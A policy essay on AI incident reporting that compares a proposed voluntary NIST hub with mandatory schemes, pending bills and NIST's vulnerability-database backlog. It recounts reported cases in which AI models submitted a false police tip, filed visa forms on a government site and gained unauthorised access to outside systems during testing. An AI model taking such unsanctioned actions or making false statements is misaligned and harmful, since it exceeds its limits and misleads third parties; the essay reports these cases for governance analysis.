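# Who should receive AI incident reports, and should reporting be voluntary or mandatory?

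## What an AI incident report is, and what its host does

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or could have caused it. Its author may be the company that built the system, one of its employees, a customer or a bystander. The host is the body that receives the report, stores it, analyses it and decides who else may see it. Incident reporting is long established in dangerous industries. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine US industries that use it, including aviation and nuclear power. The practice is new in AI, and people who agree that someone should collect the reports disagree about who should do it.

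### Two disclosures from October 2026

Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published an account on October 9.

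The other episode took place on the State Department's public visa form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 more in August. The department had processed none of them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes the applications as incomplete and traces them to practice environments that failed to load. Anthropic found out in late September and contacted the department on October 8. In December, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had revised its evaluation process.

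Every incident of this sort has three dates: when it happens, when someone detects it and when someone reports it. In Philadelphia, 72 days passed before detection and another nine before the police were told. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, which combines two delays that need different remedies. A rule giving companies a week from discovery to report would have informed the police two days sooner, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days before detection.

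A host can receive reports only of incidents that somebody has noticed, and a company can miss incidents even when it is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case among them in August, seven months after the event. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and disclosed the fourth case on September 9.

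### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim describe an incident as developing in stages. The first is a hazard, a condition of the system that could lead to trouble. In Philadelphia, the hazard was a gap in the model's instructions. The hazard becomes a situation once the system interacts with the outside world, as the Philadelphia model did when it worked on live web pages. The next stage is the event, which is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. Wei and Heim use "incident" only for near misses and harm events, and call the earlier stages issues or flaws.

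The false tip and the visa applications look like near misses under that scheme, but this classification is open to dispute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) refers to "minimal real-world impact", which implies that there was some. White House officials called the same events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The number of incidents is also unclear, since the visa forms could count as one, as two (May and August) or as twenty.

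*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists both questions, what counts as a near miss and how to count repeats, as unsolved. It also found that existing definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident by harm that has occurred, as EU law does for the serious incidents it covers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, also counts "near harm". A host that used the narrower definition could well have rejected both of Anthropic's episodes.

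A host that accepted only reports of harm would probably turn away many others. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016) in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another medical estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Nobody has shown that AI failures follow hospital ratios, but if their ratios are similar, most of the available evidence about what goes wrong would come from events that hurt no one.

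Incidents also differ in who needs protection from what. In a safety incident, the AI system harms, or nearly harms, people or things outside it. In a security incident, an outsider compromises the system, for instance by stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). A rights incident violates a legal or human right, as when a model discriminates. A host has practical reasons to keep these types separate. Engineers can often patch a security hole, and an early description of it helps attackers. AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, and other developers cannot learn from them unless someone describes them.

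Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, is a security failure that can lead to property damage. The intrusions during Anthropic's tests were a safety failure for the company and a security breach for the organisations whose systems Claude entered. In 2026, US agencies added another term, "control incident", for cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take and that breach its operator's limits.

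### Who knows the author's name

Every reader of an open report can see who wrote it, only the host knows who wrote a confidential one, and not even the host knows who wrote an anonymous one. Anonymity makes a report safer to write but harder to use, because the host cannot ring the author, as it could with a confidential report, to ask what permissions the model had. Wei and Heim cite evidence that people worry about reprisals even in anonymous systems. They also cite a survey by Harper and Helmreich (2005) in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected reports from discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents.

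An incident report may need to leave out other names too. Anthropic signed its October report but did not name the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. The State Department's involvement became public the same day anyway, through the official who spoke to Curi and colleagues.

### The host's work, step by step

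The host first sets up a form or telephone line for receiving reports and decides who may use it. Dixon and Frase (2025), as summarised by Sidhu and colleagues, propose that each report state the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people or organisations affected and the surrounding context. For severe cases, Wei and Heim suggest that the company send a short first notice and amend it as its investigation continues.

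Who may report matters as much as what they write, because knowledge of AI failures is scattered. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents they studied in generative AI cloud services. A government host starts at a disadvantage. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim quote, consumers with a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time and to a government agency 10 per cent. Accepting reports through several channels can make up for that. Dolbeer (2015) estimated that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, receives reports of 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

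Staff then triage the reports by separating incidents from false alarms and product complaints, merging duplicates, and ranking what remains by severity. National and international hosts tend to focus on serious incidents, minor ones that may foreshadow serious ones, and lessons that a whole industry could use, while local or company systems keep the rest. There is no standard classification for ranking AI incidents, so two hosts could reasonably give the same false police tip very different priorities.

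Before sharing a report, the host has to de-identify it by removing whatever would reveal the person or company behind it. The host also has to protect trade secrets, users' conversations and unpatched weaknesses. De-identification may fail because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a rival may be able to guess whose model it was from a description of its behavior. A promise of confidentiality also offers little protection if a court can order the host to hand over its files, so Wei and Heim want lawmakers to settle in advance whether courts can do that.

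A first report seldom contains enough to explain the failure, so the host follows up. Sidhu and colleagues describe two kinds of context that an investigator needs. Technical context covers what users asked, what actions the agent took and how its permissions changed. Organisational context covers design decisions, safeguards and who approved what. The developer holds much of this material, so the host needs either the company's cooperation or the power to compel it. Outside requests can also lead a developer to evidence it wasn't looking for. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth intrusion while it was assembling records to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

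Analysis means looking for causes, and for patterns that no single author could see. One report cannot show whether the Philadelphia tip came from one careless set of instructions or whether other developers also let models practise on live websites, but reports from several companies might. Safety researchers in older fields expect the analysis to lead to a remedy, and someone to check later whether the remedy worked. Wei and Heim think that AI still lacks agreed methods for most of this, from classifying incidents to investigating them.

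The host then shares what it has learned through alerts, statistics or de-identified summaries, which works better when the hosts in a field use compatible formats. In US pesticide reporting, local systems pass information up to state and national ones. Cybersecurity reporting is less coordinated. Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

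Finally, referral puts a case before someone who can act on it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does little besides take reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single point of contact and pass each one to the agency responsible. In October 2026 Anthropic made its own referrals, contacting the police, the State Department and the White House directly. Existing public databases cannot do much of this work. They filter and publish submissions, but they often lack the information needed to learn from incidents, and most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society rather than from the companies that hold the logs.

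### Seven design choices, and two aims that pull apart

Wei and Heim reduce the design of a reporting system to seven dimensions. They drew these from the literature on AI governance and from practice in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They discuss how to build such a system but leave open whether its benefits for AI would exceed its costs.

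| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety; security; rights |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity of the author | Open; confidential; anonymous |
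| Action after the report | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

The policy goal largely determines how a reporting system is designed and who hosts it. A system built for safety learning, which aims to prevent the next failure, needs many reports, including trivial ones, from the people closest to the event, who are often the ones who made the mistake. They will write candidly if doing so has no bad consequences for them. Such systems therefore tend to be voluntary, protect reporters' names, and be hosted by an agency with no power to punish.

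Accountability means holding someone responsible for a past failure. Voluntary reporting serves this purpose poorly because the worst offender can stay silent. The usual choice is a law requiring named companies to report serious harm to a regulator that can investigate and impose penalties. A report doesn't help with accountability if the regulator has promised never to use it against whoever filed it.

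The tools for learning and the tools for accountability therefore undermine each other. If voluntary reports can lead to fines, people stop filing them, and if the law shields every report, nobody is held accountable for the harm. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare in practice, and they suggest that a government that wants both may have to build two systems. The aims do not conflict in every respect, since anonymity can serve accountability as well as learning when the person reporting could not be blamed for the incident, as with a member of the public.

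Anthropic's disclosures met both aims at once. The company presented its October report as part of an effort to be open about how its models behave. The police rebuked the company, and the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up that month, declared that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Their statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, named no office to receive future reports and no penalty for withholding them. Anyone who wants a working system still has to decide which body should be the host and whether the law should compel companies to report.

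## The case for a voluntary, confidential hub at a standards agency

More than two years before the White House made its demand, Croxton, Robusto and two colleagues (2024) asked Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub open to anyone. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, published their paper, *Message Incoming*, that June. They proposed housing the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and has no general power to regulate companies. Robusto made the case again in January 2025 in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

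If an AI company's staff find that a model has a dangerous new capability or a security hole, the company can tell the public, tell the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. Croxton and colleagues saw no adequate place in the federal government to send a confidential report, whether it came from the company or from an employee who wanted to go around it. Existing public databases drew mostly on news stories, which probably cover a small fraction of what goes wrong, and they depended on the continued support of the organisations that ran them. A hub that Congress created by statute would be more likely to last, and its promises of confidentiality could have legal force.

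### How the hub would handle a report

Companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public could all file reports, as could employees acting without their employer's knowledge. The proposal called for Congress to protect these employees from retaliation. The model for that protection was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have barred employers from preventing or punishing the disclosure of an AI incident to the appropriate government agent.

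The hub would, at least at first, use two OECD definitions to set its scope. It would accept reports of "AI incidents", which by the OECD's definition involve actual harm, and of "AI hazards", which are situations that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The OECD uses "hazard" more broadly than Wei and Heim do, to cover near misses as well as flaws that have not yet led to anything. The false Philadelphia tip would therefore qualify even if it harmed nobody. Robusto's examples include a tenant-screening company that agreed to pay more than $2 million after accusations that its algorithm discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants, AI agents crashing a market, and the use of AI to advance chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

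The form would require as little information as possible but let reporters add as much as they want, because every compulsory field takes time to fill in and raises the fear of leaking something sensitive. The most important questions would be whether the failure arose by itself or through deliberate misuse, and what harm it did or could plausibly have done. With so few required fields, many reports will arrive without the logs and permission records that an investigator needs. Staff could follow up credible reports of a threat and share them with the leaders of the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments. The proposal mentions no power to demand documents, so staff would learn from a company only what it was willing to share.

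Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Only government agencies would see sensitive details of an AI system, while the public would get a less detailed version of the data. Companies that contributed reports could get earlier, real-time or more complete access. To keep this access, a company would have to let other contributors see a redacted copy of its own report without its name.

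This exchange gives a company a self-interested reason to report. A developer that reports one failure might learn of several that its rivals have had. But companies will learn little until many others report, so the first to join would be sharing information for little in return. Rivals may also guess which company filed a report, despite the redaction.

Croxton and colleagues estimate that creating and running the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. The lower figure comes from the initial funding to establish and staff NIST's AI Safety Institute. They based the upper figure on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks and had a budget of $73.9 million in fiscal year 2024. That programme is mandatory and involves writing binding rules, which is presumably why they chose about a third of its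 budget. They show no calculation for the reduction, and neither figure comes from an estimate of how many reports would arrive or how many people would be needed to read them, so the range is best taken as an order of magnitude.

Even that would be a lot of money for NIST. In *Policy Recommendations*, which accompanied Robusto's memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained of the agency's "chronic underfunding" and urged Congress to grant its full request of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal year 2025. The hub would have added between a fifth and a half to that sum.

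### Why NIST

The reasons given for choosing NIST are its expertise, lack of enforcement powers, good relations with industry and earlier experience with reports. Evidence could support or undermine each of these reasons.

On expertise, Croxton and colleagues pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had put NIST in charge of testbeds and of guidance for testing AI systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan that July gave NIST the closely related job of leading work to bring AI into standards and frameworks for incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026) described this role to a NIST workshop in May, in *AI Incident Management*. The mandate has therefore survived a change of government, but it is unclear whether NIST could hire and keep enough analysts to carry it out.

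For a confidential system, the most important reason to choose NIST is that it has no enforcement powers, so it cannot fine a company that reports an incident. Wei and Heim's review of other industries supports the general point that agencies that cannot punish may win more trust from those who report incidents. They add that a regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents, because a long list of failures in its sector reflects badly on its own work. An agency that is not a regulator faces less of that pressure.

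The hub's design weakens this advantage. Croxton and colleagues expected staff to share relevant incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which enforce the law. They wrote that "steps should be taken" to limit retribution against organisations that had volunteered reports, but did not name the steps. A host without enforcement powers gives a company's lawyers limited reassurance if it can forward the report to an agency that has them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the confidential scheme that NASA runs for the FAA and one of the models for the hub, has a rule that keeps most reports out of enforcement, and the hub would need something similar.

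Robusto cited NIST's AI safety consortium, with nearly 300 members, as evidence of good relations with industry. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, praised a House committee in 2024 for approving a bill to give NIST a role in AI reporting. Both facts suggest that companies are comfortable working with NIST, but they are weak evidence about what companies would tell it, because neither required a company to admit a failure.

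The claim that NIST has relevant experience rests mainly on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), its public catalogue of known software flaws, and also on a portal for disaster data. For the NVD, NIST's analysts add their assessments to a list of flaws that another organisation maintains, which differs from taking confidential reports from the people involved in an incident.

The obvious alternative was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already funds and manages several reporting systems. Croxton and colleagues decided against it because they saw no reason to think it could handle harms such as algorithmic discrimination or AI help with chemical and nuclear weapons. Their argument is strongest for discrimination. It is weaker for weapons, since CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which they credit with work against chemical and nuclear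 threats. The breadth of CISA's expertise also matters less if most reports resemble the intrusions of 2026, in which AI agents entered other organisations' computers.

Castro's *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also asked Congress to put a national incident database at NIST's AI Safety Institute, but proposed a different kind of system. The database would cover only incidents that cause tangible harm, and many reports would stay with the agencies that already collect them, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The institute would standardise how those agencies record AI's part in an incident and would combine their data. This plan would spare companies duplicate paperwork and use data the government already receives, but it would leave out almost all the near misses that the hub was meant to collect.

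### Why leave reporting to choice

One argument for voluntary reporting is that people who report because they want a problem fixed have reason to explain it fully, while a company that reports under threat of penalty has reason to write no more than the law demands. A voluntary system is also cheaper and quicker to start, because the host needs no binding rules, inspectors or appeals procedure. Robusto added that a voluntary system would keep policymakers informed without holding back valuable uses of AI.

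A voluntary host can also open before anyone has settled what an AI incident is. A legal duty needs a threshold clear enough to enforce, and companies exploit vague ones. Wei and Heim describe US road safety rules that left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that defects existed, answered the regulator's requests in confusing language and disputed that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. If a voluntary host defines an incident badly, it will receive some useless reports and miss some useful ones, but its staff can improve the definition as they read. Croxton and colleagues expected a classification to develop from the reports in this way. Wei and Heim note, however, that near-miss systems also need clear definitions if anyone is to learn from them.

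The strongest argument for a voluntary channel is that it can collect reports of near misses, which mandatory systems generally leave out because they cover only severe harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than one in a hundred reports involved major harm, so a law limited to major harm would have missed the rest. Those reports are worth collecting because, according to evidence they also cite, reducing near misses can reduce harm.

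The hospital study implies that people reported four or five harmless incidents for every harmful one. The other medical estimate, of up to 300, concerns how often near misses occur, whether or not anyone reports them. If both are roughly right, most near misses in hospitals go unreported even where staff have somewhere to report them. Most AI near misses could likewise go unreported if a hub did no more than accept reports.

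Near misses don't strictly require a voluntary system either. Wei and Heim point out that a law could make companies report them too. The literature they reviewed agrees that nobody should punish people for reporting their own near misses, since no harm resulted. That supports a penalty-free channel more directly than it supports letting companies decide whether to report.

### What a company gains by volunteering bad news

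This case assumes that companies would use the hub, but they may have reasons not to. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a useful report may record what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish those same facts. A company that doesn't report avoids handing over such a document, and it still benefits when its competitors' reports make the technology safer.

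Croxton and colleagues answered that voluntary reporting builds public trust, earns a company favour with enforcement agencies and makes the whole field safer, as they thought it did in cybersecurity. They expected guaranteed confidentiality to make reporting more appealing, but confidentiality conflicts with the first two benefits. The public cannot give a company credit for a report it never hears about, and an enforcement agency cannot favour a company whose name only the hub's staff know. To get either benefit, the company would have to give up some of the confidentiality that was supposed to make reporting safe. Greater safety across the field is a real gain, but companies that report nothing also benefit from it.

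The remaining reasons for a company to report are early access to data and the chance that its employees will report first. The paper noted that people at OpenAI and Google had already been willing to come forward when they believed their employers were acting unsafely. If any engineer can go to the hub with legal protection, a company that conceals an incident risks the government hearing a less flattering account from someone else. This is probably the best reason a company would have to report first, and it depends more on whistleblower protection than on anything NIST can offer. The objection also applies only to companies, since a researcher who finds a flaw in somebody else's model, or a user harmed by the model, has no such reason to keep quiet.

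### What Congress has done with the idea

Legislation to put AI incident reports at NIST slightly predates the hub proposal. On May 1, 2024, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). In their summary of the bill, Warner and Tillis (2024) argued that records of incidents and near misses let organisations spot trends, and that reporting had deepened the safety culture of industries such as aviation. In September, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9720, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). Ross and Beyer introduced a new bill, H.R. 9333, in 2026, with Jeff Hurd as a new co-sponsor. The committee text is the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (House Science Committee, 2026).

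| Proposal | What NIST would collect | Confidentiality | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, as Croxton and colleagues designed it | Incidents and hazards | Only staff know the reporter's name | $10–25 million a year |
| Secure AI Act (2024) | Incidents, in a public database within a year | For "any affected party" | No sum given |
| H.R. 9720 (2024) | No incidents yet; a study, with a report to Congress within three years | No clause | Only if Congress appropriates it |
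| H.R. 9333 (2026) | Flaws, in a national database; for incidents, a study as in 2024 | No clause | No sum given |

The Secure AI Act came closest to the hub. It would have let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics share confirmed or suspected incidents with NIST, and it defined a safety incident to include any event that raises the risk of harm. But it was narrower than the hub in other ways. It counted only danger to life, health, property and the environment, so discrimination would have qualified only where it caused psychological harm. NIST's director would have added an incident to the database only if it presented a "material" risk, giving priority to critical infrastructure, possible catastrophes and widely used systems. The bill protected the confidentiality of affected parties but did not make clear whether they included a company reporting its own failure.

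H.R. 9720 was more cautious. It would have had NIST update the NVD to include AI vulnerabilities, but for incidents NIST would only have convened interested parties to agree on definitions and judge whether voluntary tracking was worth the cost. The bill also explicitly gave NIST no new enforcement powers. CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) reports that the science committee approved the bill by voice vote on September 25, although Ross acknowledged NIST's "significant funding and scaling challenges" with the existing database. Representative Bill Posey supported the bill but wanted tighter definitions of terms such as "substantial artificial intelligence security incident", so even a voluntary scheme faced disagreement over definitions.

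Neither bill went further. Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), which tracks H.R. 9720, lists no action after the committee vote. LegiScan's *US HB9737* (2024) shows that the House version of the Secure AI Act reached a subcommittee on September 20, 2024. The bills all lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

H.R. 9333 is the successor bill now before Congress. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Rep. Deborah Ross's office, presents it as an extension of NIST's existing work on the NVD. The bill defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow an AI system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone is harmed. The gap in the Philadelphia model's instructions would arguably count as a flaw. The false tip would be an incident, and for incidents NIST would again only consider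 how a voluntary process might work. NIST could hand the flaw database to a university or another research institution. The House Science Committee sent the bill to the full House in June 2026 without a dissenting vote. The full House had not voted on it by early December, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The executive branch has moved faster. On October 16, 2026, a week after Anthropic's disclosures, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced AI agents, and the ninth is to notify the government. According to Hoefer, the document sets up channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Reporting is voluntary and NIST is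 a recipient, as the hub proposal recommended, but NIST shares the role with an agency the proposal had passed over and another it had not suggested. The scope is also much smaller than the proposed hub's. A control incident is something an agent does without instruction, so a jailbreak or a biased hiring tool would not count. Much of the design work remains, and in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

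Some lawmakers want to keep the reports in the Commerce Department but make reporting mandatory. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, June 2026) announced a bill that would require frontier developers to tell the Commerce Secretary about safety incidents, security breaches and any dangerous abilities they find in their models. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner) describes a broader proposal that would make frontier developers report accidents to NIST's own centre for advanced AI. Each violation would carry a $1 million penalty, and the centre would license the auditors who look for incidents that companies have missed. Thallam, one of the four people who proposed the hub, thinks Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime in response to the year's testing failures (*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as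 Time*, 2026). If Congress gave NIST's centre a licensing role and backed its reporting rules with penalties, companies would have less reason to see NIST as the harmless recipient that the hub's proposers had in mind.

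## What NIST's experience with vulnerabilities and disasters is worth

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is the main evidence that NIST has relevant experience, and its record is mixed. NIST has run the NVD since 2005, and security staff in government and industry rely on it to decide which software flaws to fix first. In the month before April 7, 2026, it had about 300,000 visitors a day. But since February 2024 it has also had a large backlog, which NIST no longer promises to clear.

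### How a software flaw moves through the database

One well-known entry in the NVD is CVE-2017-0144, a flaw in Windows file sharing that the WannaCry ransomware used in 2017 to spread between computers. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a programme that CISA sponsors and the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains. Researchers and software vendors submit the flaws they find to this programme, which gives each one a number and publishes a short record. NIST's software copies the record into the NVD within about an hour.

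Analysts working for NIST under contract then "enrich" the record. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes what they add:

- **A severity score.** Under version 3.1 of the industry's scoring standard, the analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network and whether they would need a user's help. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10.
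- **A weakness type**, which classifies the underlying mistake, such as a failure to check input.
- **A product list** in a format that computers can read, so that a company's security software can compare it with the programs the company has installed.
- **References** to public sources about the flaw.

Analysts spend about 80 per cent of their time on the scores and product lists, and more than half on the product lists alone. Vendors often try to supply the lists, but even large companies struggle with NIST's format, so analysts have to redo them.

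This is skilled work, but little of it resembles hosting confidential incident reports. A flaw is already public when NIST receives it. Before that, there is normally a period when only the finder and the vendor know about the flaw and a leak would help attackers, but other organisations manage it. NIST's analysts work only from public information, so they don't have to protect names, remove details or persuade anyone to tell them something embarrassing.

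An NVD entry also describes a defect rather than an event, and other people with the same software can usually reproduce the defect. An NVD-style entry for the Philadelphia case could record that the model's instructions left it free to submit web forms. It would have no obvious place for what the model wrote to the police, why Anthropic took 72 days to notice, or who had approved the instructions.

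NIST's experience would therefore be most useful for the national database of AI flaws that H.R. 9333 would create. Even that database would need some new methods, because it could be hard to tell exactly which systems a flaw affects. A developer can update a model without changing its name, and thousands of customers may have built products on it.

### How far two experts agree on severity

The auditors' test of the NVD's severity scale suggests that a scale for AI incidents would be hard to develop. Three cybersecurity specialists from the inspector general's office scored a random sample of flaws, with two of them assessing each flaw. They completed 69, and the two specialists gave identical answers for only 8, or 12 per cent. The auditors found similar inconsistency when they repeated the exercise with an AI model.

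That figure is less bad than it sounds, because two specialists had to agree on all eight questions to count as a match. If they had agreed on each question 77 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would have matched on all eight only about 12 per cent of the time (0.77⁸ ≈ 0.12). Different answers can also lead to similar scores. And these specialists were not NIST's analysts, who, according to NIST, train for several months and have every score double-checked. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how often those analysts agree.

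Even so, the specialists were applying a mature standard with a fixed set of answers, but the first people to rank AI incidents would have no such standard. They would also have to compare harms as different as a false police tip and a stolen model, which an eight-question form for software flaws was never meant to do.

### How the backlog arose

Until 2024, NIST's analysts generally kept up with new flaws. Nearly all of them worked for one contractor, under a contract reserved for small businesses. In January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor, which made the contractor ineligible for renewal. NIST's managers knew about the problem by July 2022 but had no replacement ready when the contract lapsed in February 2024, and analysis almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

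NIST announced in May that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 flaws were waiting at the start of June. The auditors calculated that NIST would have had to process around 6,200 a month to clear them in time and keep up with new ones. It has never managed more than 5,000 in a month, and even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed only about 5,300. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

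Prioritising the most dangerous flaws helped less than it should have. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and civilian federal agencies must fix those within two weeks. NIST had a process for moving these flaws to the front of the queue but no deadline for finishing them. The auditors thought one working day was reasonable and found that NIST took longer for 34 per cent of the 226 flaws they examined. NIST replied publicly that its backlog contains no flaws from the catalogue. Both claims can be true because an analyst may finish an entry days late and still keep it out of the backlog.

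NIST was also slow to accept help. In May 2024 CISA started its own enrichment programme, which did nearly all the same work, and invited NIST to issue a joint statement about it, but NIST didn't take part. NIST's system could not show that an entry's data came from CISA, and until March 2025 NIST left flaws waiting rather than publish CISA's analysis as its own. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work by the end of 2025. The direct cost to NIST was only about $200,000, or less than $10 per duplicate, so the delay probably mattered more than the waste.

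Users complained that NIST told them too little. More than 50 cybersecurity professionals wrote to Congress about it in April 2024, and the letter's organiser said neither NIST nor the Commerce Department replied. For at least four months in 2025, NIST's online dashboard gave inaccurate figures for flaws awaiting or undergoing analysis. The auditors surveyed the letter's signatories, and 75 per cent of respondents said they relied less on the NVD than before. The signatories had already complained, so they don't represent all users, and 80 per cent of respondents still thought the NVD offered something unique. But a voluntary hub would depend on people sending it reports, and they may stop if they hear nothing back.

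### Whether money and volume explain the failure

NIST accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations but objected to their account. Its lawyers argued that the NVD had lost much of its funding just as the number of flaws was rising sharply. The figures support both points. CISA paid nearly $3.8 million towards the NVD in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, and nothing in 2024. Congress also cut NIST's budget for laboratory programmes by around $20 million between those years. Submissions of new flaws rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and the auditors expected more than 60,000 in 2026, nearly ten times as many as a decade earlier.

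*NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth* (NIST, 2026) reported that the agency's analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. NIST still fell further behind, which shows that it lacked capacity and that better management alone would not have solved the problem.

But work nearly stopped in February 2024 because the contract had lapsed, not because of volume. NIST had known for a year and a half that it needed a new contract. The auditors also found that NIST had no strategic plan for the NVD and kept giving analysts other tasks, such as answering emails, while the backlog grew.

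The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General and NIST disagree about whether managers asked for more money. The Inspector General's office wrote that the division chief responsible for the NVD was unwilling to request it, citing other priorities. NIST's lawyers said the division had asked, and had received one-off payments of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. Together, these were a little over half of what CISA would have paid in two years at its 2023 rate. If NIST's account is right, the managers were less passive than the auditors suggested, but the NVD was still short of money.

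NIST's legal defence is weaker. Its lawyers said the auditors were wrong to suggest that NIST could save $800,000 over two years by scoring the severity of fewer flaws, because the law requires it to score them. The statute the lawyers cited covers only open-source software. In separate technical comments on the same draft, NIST conceded that its mandate might not require it to score every flaw independently.

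Both explanations matter for an AI hub. The NVD relied on an annual agreement with another agency for half its money, and no statute sets a deadline for its work or guarantees its staff. Congress could avoid repeating this by giving a hub its own budget and a deadline for reading reports, but managers could still fail to renew a contract on time.

NIST's latest response to the volume of flaws is to analyse fewer of them. Since April 15, 2026, it has listed every flaw but prioritised analysing those that could do the most widespread damage. It labels the others "lowest priority" and will look at one when resources allow if a user asks by email. It has moved backlogged flaws published before March 1 into a "not scheduled" category and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. NIST announced the change 13 days after the date of the auditors' draft,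 and the auditors noted that it was in line with their recommendations.

This is a reasonable compromise for software flaws, because a user who cares about a neglected entry can see it and ask for an analysis. It would work less well for confidential incident reports, because outsiders could not see which ones the host had set aside, and reports that seem trivial may contain the first signs of a pattern. The host would need to read every report at least once, even if it investigated only a few.

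### Investigating buildings that fail

NIST's work on disasters is in some ways closer to what an AI host would do. Its investigations of building failures are a more useful precedent than the Disaster Data Portal, which the hub's supporters cite, because the portal collects data from past disasters and does not take confidential reports.

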